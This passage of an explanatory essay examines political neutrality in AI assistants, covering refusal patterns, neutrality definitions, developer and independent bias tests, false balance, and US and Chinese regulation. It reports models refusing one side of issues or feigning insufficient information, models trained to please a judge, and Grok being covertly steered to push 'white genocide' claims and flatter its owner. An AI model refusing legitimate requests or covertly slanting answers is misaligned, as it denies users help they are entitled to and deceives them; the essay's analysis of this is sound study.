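When these models refused, they usually refused only one side of an issue. Haiku did this twice as often as it refused both, and Llama more than 20 times as often. Some of these refusals may be justified, since the dataset includes issues such as racially segregated schools, where many people would want an assistant to reject one side. But refusing for that reason requires judging that the question is settled, so it doesn't avoid moral judgment.

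Refusals don't seem to explain much of the difference between models in Gupta and colleagues' data, although the paper attributes much of it to refusal strategies. Leaving out every pair in which a model refused at least one prompt barely changes the scores, which are then about 71 for Haiku and 69 for Sonnet. Claiming not to have enough information, a less obvious way of declining, may matter more. Sonnet did this in at least one of its answers in about 32% of pairs, while GPT-5 almost never did.

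A high score isn't evidence of neutrality in any case. A model that supported the same party on every issue could score 100, and so could one that refused every prompt. A model that wrote an equally strong case for whichever side the user requested would score close to 0, although many people would consider it even-handed. (It would still be misleading if it presented both cases as its own beliefs, which is what these prompts ask for.)

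### Silence as part of a role

People in some jobs are expected to keep their views to themselves. A judge doesn't give interviews about whether assisted dying is wrong, and a civil servant who drafts a bill on it doesn't campaign for or against the bill. They stay silent because people on both sides need to trust the court or the government department, and both sides can accept that reason. Their silence doesn't mean they think the question has no answer.

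This kind of silence works because somebody else has the authority to decide. Voters and legislators decide whether to pass the bill. Judges stay out of public debates, but they have to rule when a case about assisted dying comes before them. With an assistant, the user would usually have that authority, and can form an opinion without the assistant's verdict. That is a good reason for the assistant to withhold its verdict, but not the information the user needs.

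The University of Chicago's 1967 Kalven Report gives a similar defence of institutional silence. It argues that a university should not take collective positions on the political issues of the day, so that its professors and students are free to take their own. It makes an exception for threats to the university's mission and to free inquiry. The policy was never meant to be value-free, because its purpose was to protect open debate.

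If the assistant is like a university and its users are like the professors and students, the Kalven Report supports an assistant that keeps its verdict on assisted dying to itself but helps users argue for either side. A university that followed the report would still let its library lend books to campaigners, so refusing to help users criticise a government would go against the purpose of the report's neutrality policy.

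The comparison with a university has limits. A university contains thousands of people who disagree in public, so students hear many opinions even if the institution takes no position. Someone who gets all their information from one assistant may not hear such a range. A company could also cite the Kalven Report when it is actually avoiding controversy to keep its customers.

The report was also about institutions, and individual teachers may have different duties. *Teaching political philosophy and academic neutrality* considers lecturers who face policies that seem morally repugnant, such as massive violations of human rights, and argues that lecturers should be impartial but not neutral. An assistant could follow a similar rule by presenting each side's arguments accurately and holding them to the same standard, while still saying that slavery was wrong.

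Another defence of silence is that it respects users' own reasoning. Fisher and colleagues list autonomy among the moral reasons for neutrality, and add that it is hard to know which political view is best. On assisted dying, this supports surveying the arguments much better than it supports refusing to answer, since people can reason better when they know the arguments. It doesn't settle whether the assistant should also give a verdict when asked. A user may want a second opinion, as they might from a friend, and it is somewhat paternalistic to assume they would simply adopt it. However, the assistant, unlike a friend, would be giving the same opinion to millions of people.

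### Is every moral choice partisan?

The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, argues that no political justification can be neutral between all ideas of the good. Any choice on a contested matter will conflict with at least one such idea, so whoever defends the choice has to reject that idea, even if the choice is to stay neutral.

Perry is right that no reason will satisfy everybody, but it is more useful to call a reason partisan only when it fails neutrality of justification in the dispute at hand. If a reason had to satisfy everybody to avoid being partisan, even "we don't deceive our users" would be partisan, because some people think deception in a good cause is fine. "We leave verdicts on assisted dying to our users" is a normative reason, but those who want to legalise assisted dying and those who want to ban it can both accept it. "We don't discuss assisted dying because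 discussing it makes suicide seem normal" relies on a claim that many supporters of legalisation reject.

A developer with a neutral reason for its policy still can't promise that the policy won't affect public opinion. *Neutralnost države* ("The Neutrality of the State", 2002), a Croatian article, separates neutrality of principle from neutrality of public policy and defends the first. Under the same approach, a developer would choose refusal rules for reasons that both sides can accept, and admit that the rules may help one side more.

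The developer also has to apply its reason consistently. If it withholds verdicts so that users can reach their own conclusions, it should do so whichever verdict the assistant would otherwise have given. The assistant should also be as willing to help a user write a speech in favour of assisted dying as one against it.

Even if an assistant declines moral questions consistently, its developer has taken a side on whether each question is open. Some supporters and some opponents of assisted dying consider the question settled, and the developer can't answer them by saying that its assistant takes no position. The developer has to defend its judgment that reasonable people can disagree about assisted dying, which it can do without claiming that either side is right.

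## Can approximate neutrality be defined and measured?

A developer with a neutral reason for its policy can still end up with a one-sided assistant, so someone has to check what the assistant writes. Checking requires a definition of neutrality that allows for degrees. Researchers and companies have proposed several, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

### Eight approximations

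Fisher and colleagues argue that strict neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single response. A model can refuse, avoid the question, survey the reasonable views, or give a one-sided answer and label it as such, which they call *output transparency*.

Three more apply to a system's behaviour across many conversations. Under *uniform neutrality*, the system gives the same answer whoever asks. Under *reflective neutrality*, it mirrors each user's leaning. Under *system transparency*, the developer publishes the model's known leanings, for example on a label. *Neutrality through diversity* applies to the whole market, where models with different leanings compete and users choose between or compare them.

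Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation on five qualities:

| Approximation | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair to all views | Leaves the user in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Survey of reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
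| Reflective neutrality | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In these ratings, none of the safe techniques leave the user in control. A developer choosing from the list therefore has to make a value judgment about how far to protect people from political content they asked for.

Uniform neutrality requires only consistency, though it looks best because it has four of the five qualities. An assistant that told everyone assisted dying is permissible would satisfy it, and Fisher and colleagues accept that a uniform system can still give biased answers. Under reflective neutrality, the assistant would instead tell a devout Catholic that assisted dying is wrong and a supporter that it is permissible. No assistant could satisfy both kinds of neutrality unless all its users agreed.

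Neutrality through diversity formally requires the variance of the models' answers to exceed some threshold. Suppose a model counts as +1 if it argues for assisted dying and −1 if it argues against. Ten models that split evenly have a variance of 1, and ten that split eight to two have a variance of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups pass, even though four out of five models in the second group argue for the same side. The definition also doesn't account for how many people use each model.

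In early 2025, Fisher and colleagues tested the response-level part of their scheme on models that are now old. They chose the approximation they wanted for each kind of question and had GPT-4o classify the responses. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o surveyed several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of its responses and Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. On questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet surveyed different views 68.8% of the time. A human check of 15 outputs per dataset found only 75% agreement, so small differences between models are unreliable. GPT-4o, which classified the responses, was also the model that came closest to the researchers' chosen approximations.

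### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a single target, *maximum equal approval*, rather than several. On a controversial question, a response should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, in equal proportions. People count as approving if they say the response fairly represents their view among others, even if they would not have chosen it themselves. This resembles Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree the text presents their views accurately.

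Stray also considers training a model until talking to it no longer changes how anyone plans to vote, a target closer to neutrality of effect. He rejects this because people sometimes ought to change their minds, and such a model would have to hide good arguments or lie to stop them.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn maximum equal approval into a formula. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two sides' approval of a response. Start by discarding any response that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other side no less. The responses that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, $P$, and the target is the one with the smallest gap:

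$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Here are some invented approval scores for responses about assisted dying:

| Response | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Survey that leans for | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Even survey | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Survey that leans against | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Case against | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

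The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the even survey. Among the other five, the even survey has the smallest gap, so it wins. Without the frontier requirement, a developer could eliminate the gap by giving an answer that both sides dislike equally.

The formula favors groups that rate harshly, though. Suppose supporters of assisted dying start giving every response 0.08 less. The even survey now scores 0.58 from supporters and 0.64 from opponents, a gap of 0.06. The survey that favors the supporters' side scores 0.62 and 0.60, a gap of only 0.02, so it becomes the "neutral" response. This would happen whether the supporters were being tactical or distrusted AI.

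To see how much approval is achievable in practice, Stray and colleagues took 20 contested American issues and found ten prompts on each, mostly from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heated. They generated eight responses to every prompt. Five were the default answers of five companies' models. For the other three, they had GPT-5.4 argue for one side, argue for the other, or give each side one short paragraph and end by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Then 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four issues and rated one response on each. These are the average scores:

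| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

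On average, each side rated the balanced response only 0.06 lower than one that argued that side's case. By the formula, the balanced response was best on 60% of the issues, and no other response was best on more than 15%. This suggests that people who disagree about gun control can still agree on what a decent answer looks like.

The average hides some hard cases. On abortion, Stray and colleagues report a 26% loss of approval among conservatives, which they attribute to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. People might well object to responses on assisted dying for the same reason. The average score of 0.68 means a rating a little below "agree", not that 68% of people approved. Participants rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale, on which "agree" counts as 0.75 and the midpoint as 0.5.

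### Who are the sides?

The result can change if the developer divides people differently. Suppose 50% of the public opposes assisted dying, 35% would allow it only for dying patients, and 15% would allow it for anyone with unbearable suffering. The developer compares a survey of two positions (a ban and limited legalisation) with a survey of all three.

| Group | Approval of the two-position survey | Approval of the three-position survey |
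|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Limited supporters | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Broad supporters | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| All supporters together | 0.68 | 0.66 |

If the sides are supporters and opponents, the two-position survey does better, because both sides rate it 0.68 and rate the three-position survey lower. The three-position survey does much better if the broad supporters count as a separate side, because the gap between the highest and lowest ratings from each side is then 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the two-position survey.

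Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides from data on what people believe. A developer that allows *k* positions can use proportionally representative clustering to guarantee representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. In this example, the broad supporters are 15% of the public, so the guarantee covers them only if *k* is at least seven. Stray thinks testing more than three to five groups may be impractical.

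This method includes a position if enough people hold it, regardless of its merits. It therefore shares the weakness of opinion polls, which would have treated slavery as an open question in 1850. Stray and colleagues allow exceptions, such as incitement to violence. Stray also thinks an assistant usually needn't mention arguments for a flat earth, but should include the best ones if the user is a flat-earther. Varying the sides with the user seems respectful, but it means the assistant is no longer neutral in the same way for everyone.

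### The developers' own tests

Companies mostly write their own prompts and use a language model as the judge. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay on Democratic healthcare policy and one on Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal.

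Since Claude was judging both itself and its competitors, Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. The two judges agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human judges in a similar exercise. Claude and GPT-5 differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's poor score therefore depends partly on whether such a response counts as helpful.

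Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19.2% of "far left" content but only 2.0% of "far right" content. Labelling articles is a different task from comparing two essays, so these results don't show that Anthropic's scores are wrong, but they are a reason to keep some human judges.

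Anthropic's test also gave Claude its usual system prompt (standing instructions given before any conversation), which told it to be even-handed in the ways Anthropic wanted, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic lists this among its caveats, along with the test's focus on American politics and on single replies. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's responses that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, which moved the model from behind Llama 4 and Grok 4 on that measure to just ahead of both.

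OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question that run from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, judged the responses for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
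- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral prompts and worse on heated ones, especially heated liberal ones. But even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret except by comparing it with another score.

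OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among responses about politics could be much higher. It could be almost 1% if 1% of all responses concern politics, and almost 10% if only 0.1% do. OpenAI attributes the low overall rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

### Tests from outside the companies

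The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the political slant of AI models. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces their summary. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of responses from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments. People saw nearly all the models as leaning left. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them.

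Perceived slant might depend more on the reader than on the text. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If this explained the results, Democrats should have seen a slant to the right, but many of them, like Republicans, saw one to the left. Readers in both parties could still perceive a plain fact as slanted because they associate it with one party.

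In June 2026 the Washington Post put questions from that study to six newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that the models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and that a reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning positions, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning positions:

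| Model | Only left-leaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from Gab, which markets it as conservative) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The Post asked every question five more times and found the results fairly stable. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said the same about the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context.

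*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a rerun that supports Anthropic's objection. The share of one-sided answers from Claude fell to 16.7% without the word limit and to 9.3% without any of the Post's instructions. ChatGPT still leaned slightly left under these more realistic conditions.

But a model can mention both sides in 30 words. This example has 27: "Supporters say dying patients should control their own deaths and avoid suffering. Opponents say life is sacred and legalisation could put pressure on disabled and elderly people." Gemini usually avoided taking a side within the limit. The Post's test is therefore reasonably good evidence of what models leave out when they have to be brief, though it is weak evidence about the answers most people get.

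### Why the scores disagree

The table compares three tests. The companies released new models between them, so each column covers different versions.

| Company | Even-handed with paired prompts (Anthropic) | Only left-leaning (Washington Post) | Liberal approval minus conservative approval (Stray and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% | 0.07 |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 0.01 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 0.06 |
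| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Meta | 66% | not tested | 0.10 |

New model versions may explain some of the differences, but a single model could easily produce mixed results like these. Suppose an assistant writes equally good essays for and against assisted dying when users request them, but replies to "Should assisted dying be legal?" with "Yes, dying adults should be free to decide." The two essays would score well on Anthropic's test. The short answer would count as one-sided under the Post's method, and OpenAI's judge would probably mark it down as a personal opinion. An assistant that answered the question with a careful survey of the arguments but refused to write either essay would do badly on Anthropic's test and better on the other two.

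The same behaviour can score badly on one test and well on another. Gupta and colleagues' consistency score penalised models for supporting whichever side the prompt favoured, while Anthropic's test gives high marks to models that do this equally well for both sides.

A model can also have a small average gap even when its individual answers favor one side. Grok has the smallest gap in the last column, but its default answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and these leanings partly cancelled out in the average. Grok's answers were also on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of the issues. On the rest, at least one other response would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

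### False balance

A test that rewards models for giving both sides can reward them for defending a terrible idea. One of Schaul's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and this counted as a balanced answer. This is *false balance*, which means presenting a weak or indefensible view as a serious rival to a much better one. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

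A tester could leave out such questions, which reduced Claude's one-sided answers from 9.3% to zero in the rerun of the Post's test. But someone had to decide which questions were "fringe", just as a developer has to decide which moral questions are settled. The result therefore means that Claude gave one-sided answers only to questions the testers thought didn't deserve two sides.

Anthropic's test could have a similar problem with evidence. Some of its prompts ask what research supports a position, and the judge checks whether both responses offer evidence of similar strength. If ten good studies support one claim and one weak study supports the opposite, an accurate model will give uneven answers and may lose marks. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, and in such cases that aim conflicts with even-handedness.

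Stray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by restricting their definition to disputes about values. It covers "Do you favour carbon taxes?" but not "Is climate change occurring?" They also expect maximum equal approval to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They haven't tested this, and the argument has at least one gap. If both sides believe the same falsehood, a response can repeat it without losing either side's approval.

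People also disagree about when a balanced answer is misleading. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Some opponents of assisted dying would say the same about an answer that surveys views on it.

### Leaning and accuracy

False balance is easier to detect if researchers measure a model's leaning and its accuracy separately. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock (2026) distinguish *viewpoint preferences*, the positions a model tends to favour, from *epistemic integrity*, its commitment to finding the truth. *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, uses the same distinction. It suggests testing prompts that encourage value-neutral forecasting and training models on examples of step-by-step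 reasoning.

One assistant might say, when asked, that assisted dying should be legal, but judge studies of existing laws by the same standard whichever side they support. Another might never give a verdict, but accept weak studies that suggest patients felt pressured to die and criticise equally weak studies that suggest they didn't. The Post's method would mark the first assistant as one-sided, and could pass the second if it mentioned both sides. Yet users who want to know what happens when a country legalises assisted dying would be better off with the first.

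A researcher could test for the second assistant's fault by showing it two versions of a study that differ only in the direction of the result, and checking whether it rates the methods differently. Researchers could also compare a model's forecasts with what later happens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% to forecasts that would help supporters of assisted dying and 60% to an equal number that would help opponents, and that 70% of each kind come true. Its average probability of 70% is correct, but it is overconfident about the forecasts that would help supporters and underconfident about those that would help opponents.

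### What a score is evidence of

A bad score is often more informative than a good one. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it has treated them differently, and the only question is whether the difference was justified. A good score rules out only the faults that were tested for, on the topics and in the languages covered. For example, a good score for even-handedness on American healthcare policy is weak evidence about how the model discusses assisted dying in Polish.

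Training a model to appear neutral can further weaken the evidence that it is neutral. Anthropic trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and Stray suggests training models on predictions of what each side would approve of. Both are sensible ways to improve a model, but the model can also learn what a particular judge rates highly. After such training, ratings from a new panel of people would be better evidence than another high score from the same judge.

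Measuring neutrality of effect would require comparing people's opinions before and after they used a model, which none of these tests does. Stray describes an early-2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with several models raised support for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. The researchers had asked the models to share their own thoughts, but not to persuade anyone. Stray points out that the shift alone doesn't prove bias, because people might have heard better arguments. To find out, researchers would have to examine what the models said.

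It also matters who runs the tests. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that, until better tools exist, technology executives effectively decide which way their models lean. Anthropic has published its prompts and judge instructions, so outsiders can repeat its test and change the parts they distrust. That makes its scores more credible than a figure like OpenAI's 0.01%, which depends on private conversations.

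Even an independent test soon goes out of date. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out that companies change their models often and that answers vary between people and between occasions. They want researchers to put the same questions to models every day or week and record the answers. An outsider could then check whether an assistant that surveyed the views on assisted dying in March was still doing so during a referendum campaign in October.

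## What follows when neutrality is promised to customers or required by government?

When a company calls its assistant neutral, researchers can test the claim. If the company also uses the claim to sell the assistant, a regulator can ask whether it misled customers. A government can also require neutrality in the models it buys, but then officials have to decide what neutrality means. The US government has required this since 2025, and its consumer protection agency now argues that AI companies have promised something similar to the public.

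### Selling to the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be *truth-seeking*, which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also show *ideological neutrality*, which means not manipulating its answers in favour of what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

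Because of that exception, the order is partly a rule about disclosure. A vendor that instructed its model to favour legalising assisted dying would break the rule if it kept the instruction secret, but might not if it showed the instruction to users. The order also told the White House's budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor has to pay for removing the model.

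Under the budget office's December 2025 guidance, agencies should get at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that needs more detail can ask what the vendor did in pre-training and post-training, how it tested for bias, and whether another company modified the model. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding the model's parameters.

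The order is not neutral in aim. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) quotes its list of objectionable ideas: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". All five are targets of the American right, and the list includes no targets of the left. But the three advocacy groups accept that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally choose which speech to adopt as its own.

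### What the Federal Trade Commission thinks users were promised

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law, so it can act on models that the government doesn't buy. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 gave it 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the resulting draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and released it on July 1, almost four months late.

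The Commission relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

The Commission starts its argument with advertising, quoting xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's claim that it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". It believes that such marketing and the products' obvious purpose together amount to a promise that the products are meant to give the best output current technology allows. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the Commission concludes that users can reasonably expect accurate answers without undisclosed ideological distortions.

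A company that promises neutral or accurate answers would break that promise if it deliberately steered its model towards some other goal. Suppose a company advertises accurate answers but secretly trains its assistant to leave out evidence that some patients who chose assisted dying felt they were a burden on their families. A user who asks why patients choose it would get a worse answer than the company promised. According to Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy*, the US Federal Trade Commission considers such promises important to consumers because people rely on them to choose a system that suits their purposes. The Commission also considers it irrelevant why a company deceived its customers.

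The Commission exempts ordinary errors caused by technical limits, and it doesn't object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. But according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), its examples of likely deception include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. An assistant that says "I don't discuss assisted dying" should be fairly safe because it tells users its policy whenever it applies it, but one that quietly changes the subject might not be.

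Companies can avoid liability by telling users what their model prioritises. The notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and neither would a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

The statement would set out for companies how the Commission intends to apply existing law, without creating new law. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, published after comments closed on July 31, reports that the Commission had not finalised the proposal or said when it would.

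### The argument about Colorado

The Commission's main example of a state law that could encourage deception is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. Colorado's legislature replaced the original act in May 2026, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. It covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. The Commission worries that developers could be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways, and might protect themselves by altering accurate outputs to make results more even between groups while still advertising accuracy. In the Commission's view, obeying Colorado's law would be no defence, and federal law would override any state law that required such deception.

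Making results more even can make them more or less accurate, depending on the case. Suppose a lender's software predicts that 90% of applicants from one group will repay a loan and 80% from another. If the second group's true rate is also 90%, and the software underestimates it because of incomplete records, raising the prediction to 90% makes the results both more even and more accurate. But if the true rate is 80%, the same change makes them less accurate, and a lender who paid for the best available prediction can fairly complain if nobody mentioned the change. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the consumer group NCLC accuses the Commission of treating every attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy.

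Even in the second case, the developer could tell the lender about the change. The Commission accepts that a sufficiently prominent disclosure prevents deception, so a developer could apparently obey both laws. The three advocacy groups add that Colorado's law requires documentation and notices to consumers, and that developers are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or otherwise supported. The Commission could reply that the law still obstructs federal policy by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is weaker than the Commission's claim that a state is forcing companies to deceive people, and federal courts have not ruled on either argument.

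### No unaltered model to return to

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the Commission to withdraw the whole statement. They first argue that no model has an objective, unaltered state that a developer could return it to, since post-training always involves choices and a model isn't much use without it. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen also objects that the Commission treats accuracy as a model's natural state.

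The fact that all training involves choices is a good objection to any rule that requires companies to stop steering their models, but a weaker one to a rule that requires them to keep their promises. The company that hid evidence about patients who felt like a burden could not use this defense, because it had promised accuracy and deliberately provided something else.

The objection is stronger when users ask about values. The Commission could look up the share of patients who mention being a burden, but it has no similar way to find the "best output" for a user who asks whether assisted dying is wrong. Some people would defend answering with a survey of views, others with a refusal or a verdict. An official who decided that one of these departed from the best answer would be taking a side.

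The Commission's focus on deliberate steering could also bring more scrutiny to a developer that corrects a political slant than to one that leaves it in place. Waight and colleagues found that a model can pick up a government's propaganda from its pre-training text, in which case the developer may not have steered it deliberately. A developer that noticed the slant and trained the model to give more space to the government's critics would be making a deliberate choice and could face questions about whether users expected it.

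### Why a standard of accuracy could favour viewpoints

The three groups' main legal argument is that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about what their models say. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to display as protected expression. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency announcing that newspapers had promised to report the truth, then ordering any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or carry a permanent warning.

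The groups argue that officials cannot apply a standard of accuracy without examining a model's output, and that even a fair-minded official would discourage developers from building models with a point of view. The Commission's examples are also one-sided. It warns about developers who correct supposed "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", which are both aims of the American left. The groups point out that a later Commission could use the same power over models' answers about climate science or vaccines.

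The Commission could reply that developers may build a model with any viewpoint if they disclose it, but the groups think the required disclosure would itself be a statement of belief. A company can truthfully say "we tell our assistant to survey the main views on assisted dying". The Commission might instead want the company to say that it puts its ideology ahead of accuracy, which the company may sincerely deny. American courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, and the groups think a duty to publish system prompts might qualify.

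Some organisations that share the administration's dislike of state regulation also object to the proposal. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the free-market R Street Institute agrees that a patchwork of state laws is a problem, citing more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending across the country. But it wants Congress to write national rules and warns the Commission against "algorithmic speech policing". The libertarian Cato Institute shares the concern about state laws but asks the Commission to take a narrower view of its own powers.

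### Why hidden aims are still a problem

The proposal's opponents provide some of the best evidence for the Commission's concern. The three groups report that after one update, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things, and that after another, it heaped unrealistic praise on Elon Musk, xAI's owner. They say there is a long history of evidence that Musk or others at the company steered Grok's output against users' reasonable expectations.

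Those changes were easy to notice because they were crude. A model that slightly understated one side's evidence on assisted dying would be much harder to catch, since each user sees only a few answers and has nothing to compare them with. Competition between companies doesn't help customers avoid a slant they can't see. The Commission also cites a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, which reported that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

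The Commission can also demand company documents, which may give it evidence that outside researchers lack. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), it ordered seven chatbot companies in 2025 to report on their safety practices and handling of data. PYMNTS points out that the Commission has no test for telling an honest mistake from deliberate steering, and no one can determine a developer's aims from the finished model. An internal instruction to play down one side's evidence would be far better proof of deliberate steering than a large sample of the model's answers.

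The same reasoning would protect people from hidden aims unrelated to politics. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that users might reasonably expect an assistant to recommend products for their benefit, not that of paid partners. Someone looking for a hospice would have good reason to be angry if the assistant secretly favoured hospices that paid.

A law against hidden aims protects users only if officials enforce it evenly. The three groups say the administration never investigated xAI over Grok and gave it a $200 million defence contract shortly after one of the incidents. They contrast this with the treatment of Anthropic, which Trump called a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using its models. That dispute was also about the company's terms for military use. The groups' complaint is a reason to distrust these officials,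 but hidden steering is still deceptive.

### Openly required values in China

Since August 2023, interim rules in China have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The companies' models must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity.

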